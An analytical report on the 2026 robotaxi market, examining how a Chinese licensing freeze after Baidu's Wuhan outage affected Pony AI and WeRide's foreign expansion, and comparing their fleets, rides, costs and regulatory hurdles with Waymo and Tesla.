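On the May call, a UBS analyst asked WeRide how it would balance China and foreign markets, given the tighter rules at home. Jennifer Li, the chief financial officer, said both were important but some foreign markets offered a "clearer and faster path" to good robotaxi economics. She cited higher prices, partnerships and friendly regulation.

The last of these may have referred to the freeze. But Li also said WeRide had started building its foreign business in 2021, and its growth abroad gives it plenty of reason to continue. Foreign revenue was 146.9 million yuan in the third quarter of 2026, up 171.5% from a year earlier. That implies about 54 million yuan in the third quarter of 2025, or 32% of that quarter's revenue. Li put the share for all of 2025 at about a third. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 45.7%, about 14 percentage points higher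 than in the same quarter of 2025.

Most of WeRide's foreign revenue came from robotaxis. Its robotaxi revenue was 35.3 million yuan in the third quarter of 2025, according to Quartr, and grew 204% to about 107 million a year later. More than 90% of the later figure, or at least 97 million yuan, came from abroad.

Some of this revenue probably came from selling cars to partners. If WeRide sold partners the 200 cars that joined its Middle Eastern fleet that quarter, at an assumed 300,000 yuan each, the sales brought in 60 million yuan. The remaining 37 million, spread over an average of 500 cars, comes to about 800 yuan ($120) per car per day. A car in China that gives 21 rides a day at 20 yuan each takes in 420 yuan, and WeRide has to pay the running costs out of that, whereas abroad the partner usually pays them.

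The calculation is rough, since the sale price and the number of cars sold are guesses. If WeRide sold fewer cars than assumed, it earned even more from each car in service. A company with that gap between markets would want to expand abroad even without the freeze. Li said that WeRide chooses cities partly by how much passengers pay per mile, and that its Middle Eastern subsidiary had already made a net profit in 2025.

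WeRide's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, rose from 32.9% to 43.0% in a year. The company credited its foreign business and its driver-assistance systems, according to 凤凰网财经's *文远知行第三季度收入增长88%创单季新高，经调整亏损扩大22.1%* (2026).

Neither Pony AI's nor Baidu's quarterly results allow the same comparison.

### Pony AI's 4,000 cars

Pony AI's foreign plans grew much faster than WeRide's. On April 24, it announced an overseas version of its seventh-generation robotaxi that would support deploying more than 1,000 cars in foreign markets, according to *Pony.ai Drives Commercialization at Scale with Lower-Cost Robotaxis*. On August 14, Pony AI and Uber announced plans for more than 2,000 cars in Europe alone. By then, Pony AI was reporting more than 4,000 planned cars across all foreign markets.

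This is the best evidence that the freeze pushed a company abroad. Pony AI could not freely add cars in China for most of those sixteen weeks, and it quadrupled its foreign target. However, the April plan is an imperfect baseline because Pony AI announced it ten days after the ministries' meeting and may already have known that permits would be harder to get. If so, it could have started reacting to the freeze before April 24.

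But Pony AI had talked about thousands of cars before the outage. In the March agreement on Zagreb, the three partners planned to grow to "a fleet of thousands" over the next few years, in Croatia and possibly other markets. The August announcement gave a firmer number and added four cities. In April, Pony AI's goal for the end of 2026 was 20 cities, nearly half of them abroad, and in November it was still 20.

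Uber also had reasons to sign. In February it had started offering self-driving companies services including mapping, fleet financing and help with regulators, according to *Pony.ai and Uber plan more than 2,000 robotaxis across five European cities* (Nordqvist, 2026). Uber wants several suppliers, and was also working with WeRide in Zurich and Madrid.

Pony AI also could not simply ship its idle Chinese cars to Europe. The overseas version has to meet local rules and suit local roads and customers, and each city needs its own preparation. The freeze lasted about three months, which was too short for much of that work. It could have made Pony AI more eager to sign agreements and to announce a large total shortly before its second-quarter results, but it probably had no influence beyond that.

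The status of the 4,000 cars is also unclear. In August, chief executive James Peng said partners had already contracted for them, with the timing dependent on permits and other requirements, according to The Standard's *China's Pony.ai plans to deploy more than 4,000 robotaxis abroad*. Three months later, Pony AI's filing *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* described agreements for the same 4,000 as still under negotiation. The filing deserves more weight because it is later and the company has a legal duty not to mislead investors in it. Signed contracts may cover only some of the cars.

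Even a contract does not always mean that cars have been ordered. Nordqvist points out that Uber had not placed firm orders for the 2,000 European cars, that the cars were neither approved nor in service, and that the partners had not named the four additional cities or set a timetable.

| | In service or in the fleet | Promised |
|---|---|---|
| Pony AI, Zagreb | 10 cars in early May | Part of over 2,000 in Europe, no date |
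| Pony AI, all foreign markets | No figure given in August | Over 4,000, no date |
| WeRide, Middle East | About 600 at the end of October | At least 1,200 by 2027 |
| Baidu, eastern Switzerland | Road tests since June | Regular driverless service in early 2027 |

In May, Zagreb's ten cars served only selected users and had a person behind the wheel, according to an AFP report that Nordqvist cites. By early September the fleet had completed "thousands" of rides, according to Gasgoo's *Pony.ai, Verne Launch Europe's First Fully Driverless Robotaxi Passenger Testing* (2026). If the fleet stayed at ten cars and gave 5,000 rides in the 155 days after the launch, each car averaged about three rides a day, compared with 21 for WeRide's cars in China.

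The driverless tests began with invited passengers on a 22-kilometer route between Verne's headquarters and the airport. By October, customers could also book Zagreb rides in Uber's app (Browning, 2026, *Uber to bring Pony AI’s robotaxis to London network alongside Wayve*). Pony AI had described this as coming soon about six months earlier. Pony AI is making progress in Zagreb, but the service is too small to have made up for any meaningful loss of growth in China.

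### Who buys the cars?

Most Chinese robotaxis abroad run under joint deployment, with a partner paying for the cars.

| Task | Pony AI in Zagreb | WeRide abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Supply the driving technology | Pony AI | WeRide |
| Buy and own the cars | Verne | A ride-hailing platform, a local customer or a separate fleet owner |
| Run the local fleet | Verne | Local partners |
| Find passengers and take payment | Verne and Uber | Uber, Grab or a local platform |

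In the simplest arrangement, the passenger pays the platform, which keeps a commission and passes the rest to the fleet owner. The owner pays for charging, cleaning, repairs and staff, and pays the technology company a license fee or a share of the revenue. The technology company may also profit from selling the car. These roles can vary by city. *Pony.ai and Uber Expand Partnership to Deploy Over 2,000 Robotaxis in Europe* (2026) does not specify who will own the cars in each market or the financial terms.

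The numbers in this example are invented but plausible. A car costs $45,000 and takes in $200 a day. The platform keeps $40 and running costs are $90, which leaves $70. If a partner owns the car, the partner pays the technology company $30 of the $70.

| Per car | Technology company owns it | Partner owns it |
|---|---|---|
| Technology company's investment | $45,000 | $0 |
| Technology company's daily income | $70 | $30 |
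| Partner's daily income | $0 | $40 |
| Time for the owner to recover the cost | 21 months | 37 months |

The technology company gives up more than half its daily income, but its cash no longer limits how many cars it can run. If each car costs 300,000 yuan, Pony AI's 4,000 foreign cars would cost 1.2 billion yuan, or about $179 million, which is ten times its capital spending in the third quarter of 2026. Pony AI has $1.15 billion in cash and similar assets, so it could afford this, but would have less left for research and its Chinese fleet.

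The partner also takes on much of the risk. If a regulator closes a service for four months, the technology company loses its fee, but the owner is left with idle cars that are losing value, as Baidu was in Wuhan. In the example, a four-month closure would cost the partner about $4,900 per car in lost income and extend the payback period from 37 months to 41.

Joint deployment, in which partners fund the fleets, was not a response to the freeze. Pony AI was already promoting it in January (*Pony.ai Expands Robotaxi Commercialization With ATBB*), and by May WeRide had used partners' capital in all its markets outside China. WeRide's Chinese service did not yet earn enough to attract such partners, which gave the company, with its heavy losses, another reason to prefer foreign growth regardless of the freeze.

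### Did the outage damage trust abroad?

After about 100 of Baidu's cars stopped at the same time, foreign cities and fleet owners had good reason to ask questions. If regulators abroad had lost confidence in Chinese robotaxis in general, Baidu would likely have suffered first.

Baidu's expansion into Switzerland went ahead. Baidu and PostBus received approval for their service, AmiGo, on or shortly before June 12, according to 财闻's *百度与PostBus获准在瑞士东部推出自动驾驶出租车服务* (2026). Most of Apollo Go's Wuhan fleet was still parked then, ten weeks after the outage. Road tests had begun by June 15, as TechNode's *Baidu’s Apollo Go begins Swiss road tests With PostBus autonomous service* (2026) reported, and the partners planned regular driverless service for early 2027.

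AmiGo will serve areas with little public transport around Lake Constance and in the Alpine foothills. A stopped car blocks fewer people there than on a Wuhan ring road, but mobile coverage can be patchy in the hills. If a lost cloud connection did cause the Wuhan outage, Swiss regulators would want to know what the cars do when the signal drops. The launch depends on meeting all safety and regulatory requirements. This standard wording could cover a test of how the cars handle a lost signal, but it doesn't show that anyone has demanded one.

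Uber also kept working with Baidu. On August 20, more than four months after the outage, Uber added Baidu's driverless Apollo Go cars to its app in Dubai, starting in the coastal districts of Jumeirah and Umm Suqeim (Cabral, 2026, *Uber and Baidu start driverless taxi service in Dubai*). Customers who ordered an ordinary UberX or Comfort ride could now get a driverless car (Gokulan, 2026, *No driver, no problem?*).

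Uber is not a neutral judge of Chinese robotaxis, because it owns more than 5% of WeRide and needs self-driving partners to supply its app. But if Uber had thought dozens of Baidu's cars might stop in traffic at once, it would have had little to gain by adding them in one of its most visible robotaxi markets. It had other suppliers, including WeRide in the same city.

Other regulators also continued to approve Chinese services. Spain licensed WeRide in September, and Croatia let Pony AI test without a safety driver. Qatar's transport ministry reported in July that Pony AI's safety performance in Doha had exceeded expectations, according to Gasgoo. These examples are weaker evidence about Baidu, because a regulator could distrust Baidu and still approve its rivals.

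The visible cases are also a biased sample, because companies announce approvals and new partners but not the cities that drop out of talks. A regulator might also have asked for more tests, or a fleet owner for compensation if cars stand idle. The approvals make a general loss of trust very unlikely, but the outage could still have slowed some negotiations or made contracts more expensive.

### Where Chinese software faces limits

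The freeze could not have pushed Chinese robotaxi companies into the United States, because American rules had already largely closed that market. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department finalized a rule on connected vehicles, meaning cars that communicate with outside networks. Starting with model year 2027, it bans the import and sale of passenger cars with communication software, or automated driving software at Level 3 or above, from companies under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction. A similar ban on communication hardware starts with model year 2030.

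The government worries that such a car can record its surroundings and passengers, and that someone with access to its systems could interfere with it remotely. Both risks are greater with a robotaxi than with a private car, because a robotaxi has many cameras, drives all day and receives guidance from a control center.

Joint deployment does not avoid this rule, because the software would still come from a company under Chinese jurisdiction even if an American partner owned every car and employed all the local staff. Uber can therefore offer Pony AI's cars in Zagreb but could not build the same kind of service in Chicago.

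Europe was more open in 2026. The European Union has a common technical approval for automated driving systems, but national governments still decide who may use the roads and run taxi services, as Nordqvist explains. A company that wants to enter cities in several countries therefore faces more paperwork, but one government can admit a Chinese operator even if its neighbor does not.

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act that could limit Chinese firms' access to Europe. It would allow restrictions on suppliers the Commission considers high-risk, in fields that include connected and automated vehicles. The European Parliament and the national governments have to agree on a text before it can become law. The September approvals in Spain and Croatia show that Chinese driving systems could still enter EU countries then. Britain had no general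 ban on them either, since Pony AI was testing on roads in Manchester by mid-November.

The debate in Europe is partly about data. The Next Web's *Pony.ai and Uber to put more than 2,000 Chinese robotaxis* noted in August that questions about data were increasing as Pony AI prepared to expand. Storing recordings in Europe and giving local partners control of them might address some privacy concerns. These measures would do less to ease fears of outside interference, because the technology company would still have to update the software.

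European restrictions could do far more damage to Pony AI's foreign plans than the Chinese freeze did to its business at home. The freeze held up new cars for about three months. About half of the 4,000 cars the company plans to run abroad are meant for Europe, and a ban there on Chinese driving software could block all of those.

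## Did Waymo and Tesla gain ground?

Waymo pulled further ahead of Baidu in 2026 because Baidu lost most of its rides as a result of the Wuhan outage. But Waymo lost ground in fleet size to Baidu's Chinese rivals Pony AI and WeRide, which together reported about 1,000 fewer cars than Waymo had in the spring and almost 600 more by the autumn. Tesla expanded too, but mainly in Texas and Florida, where Chinese licensing made no difference.

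The freeze could bring Waymo and Tesla very few passengers directly, because neither runs robotaxis in China and the US rule on connected vehicles keeps Chinese operators out of America. Commuters in Wuhan who could no longer hail an Apollo Go car took a taxi, a bus or the subway instead. Waymo and Tesla could benefit only indirectly, for example if an investor, a foreign city or a partner such as Uber lost patience with Chinese suppliers.

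### Fleets at three dates

Waymo says little about its fleet size, so the best counts come from its safety recalls. A company that finds a safety defect has to tell the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) how many vehicles may have it. Waymo's cars share most of their software, so a software recall usually covers all or nearly all of them.

| | Nearest the outage | Nearest the July resumption | Latest |
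|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 3,791 (May 1) | 3,871 (June 12) | 4,488 (November) |
| Pony AI | about 1,500 (late March) | 1,975 (June 30) | 2,768 (September 30) |
| WeRide | about 1,300 (April 30) | over 1,800 (July 31) | over 2,300 (October 31) |
| Baidu | not published | not published | not published |
| Tesla | no figure | no figure | 1,107 Cybercabs registered in Texas (late November), plus Model Ys |

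Waymo's May and June counts come from two recall letters (NHTSA, 2026; NHTSA, 2026), and the November count comes from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). A December 2025 recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to *Waymo 5th Generation Ads recalled over injury risk* (itsrecalled, 2025), which reproduces the regulator's data. If Waymo added cars at a steady rate between December and May, it had about 3,600 when Baidu's cars stopped in Wuhan.

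These counts don't all measure the same thing. The December and June recalls covered only cars with the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system, so those counts may leave out some newer cars. Pony AI's and WeRide's counts may include cars that are not yet carrying passengers.

Even so, the difference in growth is too large for definitions alone to explain. Waymo added about five cars a day from December to May and just over three a day from May to late November. Pony AI added more than eight a day over the summer.

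Waymo wants to grow much faster. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) relays a Semafor report that the company aims to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026. It will almost certainly miss that goal, because it would have to add about 3,500 cars in the last month of the year. To reach 20,000 by the end of 2027, it would have to add about 39 cars a day, some twelve times its recent pace.

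### Rides, cities and drivers

Waymo was giving about 500,000 paid rides a week in the spring, according to the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinizes London's mayor. In November the company reported more than half a million, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Both figures are rounded, so weekly rides could have grown a good deal between the two dates.

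Waymo gave a record 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to figures from the state's utilities regulator reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger.

*4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates that Waymo had at least 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles combined in September, and at least 1,500 in eight other areas. The California cars therefore averaged up to 24 rides a day, close to the 21 that WeRide reports for China. If Waymo's other cars were equally busy, the company gave roughly 600,000 rides a week nationwide.

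| Average rides per week | Waymo | Baidu, fully driverless |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2026 | about 500,000 (spring) | about 246,000 |
| Second quarter | no separate figure | about 77,000 |
| Latest | over 500,000 (November) | at most about 208,000 (third quarter, estimated) |

Waymo gave roughly twice as many rides as Apollo Go before the outage and more than six times as many in the following quarter. The gap then probably narrowed a little as Baidu's Shenzhen service grew. Baidu doesn't say how many of its driverless rides were paid, so the gap in paid rides may be wider.

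Pony AI and WeRide do not publish total rides, but their revenue gives a rough upper limit. If passengers paid 20 yuan on average, Pony AI's third-quarter robotaxi service revenue would cover at most about 185,000 rides a week, and WeRide's Chinese revenue about 40,000. With Baidu's maximum, the total for the three companies would be about 430,000, fewer than Waymo provides alone. This estimate depends heavily on the fare, and at 10 yuan the total would be about 650,000. Waymo may well provide more rides than all three combined, although Pony AI and WeRide together report more cars than Waymo.

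City counts are even less comparable than fleets.

| | Latest count | What it includes | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 13 areas, or 14 cities | Places with passenger service | None in the regular service |
| Tesla | 9 | Places with passenger service | In the San Francisco Bay Area |
| Baidu | 30 cities | Also places where it only tests | None in its fully driverless service, but present in London |
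| Pony AI | Goal of 20 cities by year-end | China and abroad | None in its fully driverless service, but used in some newer markets |
| WeRide | 13 countries | Countries where it is active | Varies by city |

Waymo operated in 14 cities after opening in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026), which implies 11 at the time of the July resumption. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gives 13 operating areas. Waymo also enlarged existing areas, adding nearly 250 square miles (about 650 square kilometers) in five of them within a week in late October (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

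### Tesla and the Cybercab

Tesla began its robotaxi service with the Model Y, an ordinary electric SUV. In September 2026 it added the Cybercab, a purpose-built two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, in Austin, Texas. The Cybercab reached Dallas in November (Kothari, *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*). Tesla also serves six other cities in Texas and Florida, and the San Francisco Bay Area, where California requires a driver to supervise the car.

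Kothari says Tesla has concentrated on Texas and Florida because their lighter regulation makes it easier to add cars and expand service areas. This explains Tesla's growth much better than anything that happened in China.

Tesla's Cybercab count raises the same problem as Pony AI's. Texas had 1,107 Cybercabs on its register in late November, but riders had spotted only 518 (Hale, 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*). Tesla registered 285 of the 1,107 on November 26, so riders had little time to spot those. Excluding them, riders had spotted 63% of the registered cars. The remaining 304 may have been in storage or testing, or riders may not have noticed them.

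Tesla had driven far fewer miles without a human driver than Waymo. Tesla's robotaxis reached one million unsupervised miles around September, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*. Waymo had passed 270 million by the end of June.

The Cybercab could also be difficult to clear from a road after a breakdown. Chief executive Elon Musk told shareholders on December 3 that Tesla staff move stuck cars remotely and that software for owners to do so was unfinished, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). If many cars lost their connection at once, as Baidu's reportedly did, staff could not move them remotely, and nobody could get in and drive them away.

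In China, Tesla offers driver assistance in ordinary cars, which the freeze did not affect. Approval for more advanced driver assistance would help Tesla compete with companies such as XPeng for car sales, but it would not allow Tesla to carry passengers without a driver.

### Waymo's setbacks

The closest American parallel to Wuhan was the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, which left Waymo's cars stalled in the streets. Semafor called it similar but less dramatic. The cause was outside the company, apparently unlike in Wuhan, but in both cities one problem affected many cars at once.

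Waymo kept growing after the San Francisco stoppage. Its recalls covered about 700 more vehicles on May 1 than in early December. But its driving software kept causing problems throughout 2026.

| Recall | Vehicles | Fault | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Passing stopped school buses | Software update |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowing, then driving into standing water | Operating changes from April 20 |
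| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entering closed freeway construction zones | Freeway pause and software update |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes | Freeway pause, with no final fix yet |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Failing to stay stopped for police hand signals | Software fix before the recall notice |

A recall of this kind rarely takes cars off the road. Instead, Waymo changes the software or limits where the cars may drive. The school-bus fault, for example, entered the software on August 20, 2025, and Waymo replaced that version on November 5, a month before the recall, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The flood recall followed an incident on April 20, when an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40-mile-an-hour road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

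Only one of the Waymo incidents mentioned here injured anyone. On January 23, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, and the regulator opened an investigation (NHTSA, 2026).

The freeway problem restricted Waymo's service the most. After more than a dozen incidents in construction zones, Waymo paused freeway rides in May and recalled its cars in June (Miller, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*). It gradually resumed the rides from late July, but the cars kept making the same kind of mistake. Rivers lists eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. In a separate incident, a Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past police cars that were slowing traffic.

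California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had offered these rides in only five of its 13 areas, but those five have more than four-fifths of its cars, by Herger's figures. Waymo still operates on ordinary streets in all 13 areas, but it has lost some longer and faster trips.

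### How the regulators responded

California restricted only one company on one type of road, and officials explained why, while China stopped new licenses for every robotaxi company and published no cause for the outage.

California was stricter in one respect, because it took cars already in service off the freeways, while China let licensed cars keep running outside Wuhan. The Californian ban also has no end date and will last until Waymo shows that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

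The American approach gives outsiders much better information. NHTSA's recall records include the fault, the number of vehicles and often the software version, so a rival or a foreign regulator can check for the same weakness. But public reporting did not guarantee a repair. Waymo issued a recall in June because its cars were entering construction zones, and they were doing it again by October.

Waymo's first freeway pause lasted from May to late July, nearly the same months as the Chinese freeze. Waymo could still add cars, but its growth was also constrained. Hubbard describes its summer in California as sluggish, and its record month came only after freeway trips resumed. The pause may have reduced demand, though summer holidays could have too.

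### London

Waymo and the Chinese companies can compete directly only outside the United States and China. The ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft don't depend on a single supplier, so they often work with both Waymo and its Chinese rivals. Uber offers Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta, Baidu's in Dubai and Pony AI's in Zagreb.

Several of these companies are preparing to serve the same passengers in London. Baidu began road tests there in July with Uber and with FREENOW, a European taxi app that Lyft owns. Its RT6 cars carry safety operators. The FREENOW trial started in the northwestern borough of Brent, and the app plans to offer public rides from 2027, according to TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026). When Baidu announced the tests, four months after the outage, passengers still could not hail its cars in Wuhan.

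Pony AI is further behind. Browning reported in the autumn that Uber plans to add Pony AI's cars to its London app, but in mid-November the company's British road tests were in Manchester.

Waymo announced its London plans first. In October 2025 it planned to run a service there during 2026 (Moran, 2025, *Waymo is planning to run autonomous ridehailing in London*). It began testing with a driver at the wheel and no passengers. One London Assembly page lists 24 Waymo cars in the city and another lists 100, perhaps because the fleet grew between the two.

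Uber carried paying passengers before any of these companies did. It launched its service on September 3 with Wayve, a British self-driving company, and every car has a licensed driver. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that Britain has two legal routes for such services.

| | Private hire license | Automated Passenger Services permit |
|---|---|---|
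| Who grants it | Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority | The national Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), with TfL's consent |
| Driver | Must sit in the driver's seat and is legally responsible | Not necessarily required |
| Available | Before 2026 | From May 15, 2026 |
| Use in London by September 4 | Wayve and Uber | No operator had completed the first stage |

Baidu, Pony AI and Waymo could start with drivers under private hire rules, but each needs the new permit to operate without them. The DVSA examines the application, inspects the operation and vehicles, asks TfL for consent and consults the emergency services, according to DVSA's *Apply for an Automated Passenger Service (APS) Permit*. Another government agency must approve the vehicle, though the two assessments can run at the same time.

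A first permit would not secure the market for long. Pilot permits will last about 12 to 18 months, and later ones at most five years, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport adopted Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations* (2026). TfL's approval for Wayve's supervised service covers only up to 15 cars for a year, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee.

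TfL's consent is probably the hardest part. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reports that TfL had promised guidance on how it would decide, but in October still had no date for publishing it. The committee worried about congestion, wheelchair access and poor coordination with emergency services. It also doubted that safety results from American cities would apply in London. That weakens Waymo's main advantage, its safety record, which by its own analysis shows 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers.

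Baidu's main problem is the unexplained outage in Wuhan. Transport for London could reasonably ask for an explanation before consenting, and Waymo should expect similar questions about San Francisco.

By September, a driverless launch in London in 2026 had become unlikely for anyone. *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year* (Kersley, 2026) attributes the delay to infighting at TfL, technical problems and a power struggle in City Hall. The Chinese freeze had no visible part in the delay and gave Waymo no lead there. Tesla announced nothing for Britain at its December meeting.

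### What the cars cost

The available figures only partly support the common claim that Chinese companies have the advantage of cheaper cars, because the figures cover different things.

| Car | Figure | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu RT6 | 204,600 yuan (about $28,000) | 2024 | Baidu's stated cost per vehicle |
| Pony AI robotaxi | Under 230,000 yuan (about $34,000) | Target for mid-2027 | Parts, including the vehicle itself |
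| Tesla Cybercab | $29,990 | November 2026 | Sale price, with one month of the self-driving subscription |
| Waymo | No published figure | | |

The Cybercab figure is a sale price, so we can't tell from it what Tesla spends to build the car. *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries* (Klender, 2026) reports that buyers must also pay $299 a month for the self-driving software. Over five years, with the first month included in the price, the total comes to about $47,600. Tesla could therefore sell the car for less than it costs to build and still make money on it. Tesla planned only a few sales in December, with larger numbers in 2027.

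Pony AI's figure is a target for the cost of parts, so it leaves out assembly, software development and the staff who support the cars. Baidu's is two years old. None of the three figures measures the cost of running a robotaxi.

Waymo's cars are probably much more expensive, but the difference matters less in America than in China because fares are higher. Suppose a Waymo costs $100,000, which is $66,000 more than Pony AI's target for its own cars, and both cars last five years at 21 rides a day. Each would provide about 38,000 rides, so the Waymo would cost about $1.70 more per ride. That is more than half of a 20-yuan ($3) fare in China, but less than a tenth of a $20 fare in San Francisco.

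Waymo can also afford the difference for now. Another 16,000 cars at $100,000 each would cost $1.6 billion, and Waymo arranged $5 billion of debt financing in September, according to Stumpf. Cheap cars should help Chinese companies most in places such as London and the Gulf, where a local partner can compare their offers with Waymo's.

The national comparison is also less clear because Waymo buys vans from Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese group Geely, and adds its own driving system. In August, Waymo opened the resulting vehicle, the Ojai, to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*).

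### Did the freeze cost China its lead?

China did not have a clear lead before the outage. Baidu, Pony AI and WeRide together probably had about as many robotaxis as Waymo, or somewhat more, but Waymo gave about twice as many rides as Baidu, the largest of the three. China's advantages were cheaper cars, faster production and more companies able to run a service.

The freeze did little damage to those advantages. It reduced Pony AI's midyear fleet by at most about 300 cars, which the company could add in five weeks at its summer pace. Waymo added roughly that many during the entire freeze. The three-month halt would have mattered more if Waymo's growth had not slowed.

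Repeated halts would be more serious. China froze approvals in late 2024 and again in April 2026, about 18 months apart. If it froze them for three months in every 18, companies could add cars only five-sixths of the time. Pony AI, at its summer pace of 8.6 cars a day, would then average about 7.2 over the long run, still more than twice Waymo's recent rate. The argument that fast production outweighs a short halt is therefore convincing for fleet size.

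Fleet size is only part of leadership, though. Cheap cars are worth little if they sit idle for lack of permits or passengers, and WeRide's low Chinese revenue suggests that many of its cars were idle even after the freeze. Waymo appears to get more rides from its fleet, and it charges American fares for them. It will keep that advantage unless Chinese operators find enough passengers for their new cars.

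Technical failures affected the competition more than the freeze did. Baidu lost more than two million rides in one quarter after its cars stopped in Wuhan, and Waymo lost its freeway service twice because its cars kept entering closed lanes. If Waymo fixes that fault and gets anywhere near 20,000 cars in 2027, the Chinese companies will lose their growth advantage, no matter how quickly Chinese cities issue permits.
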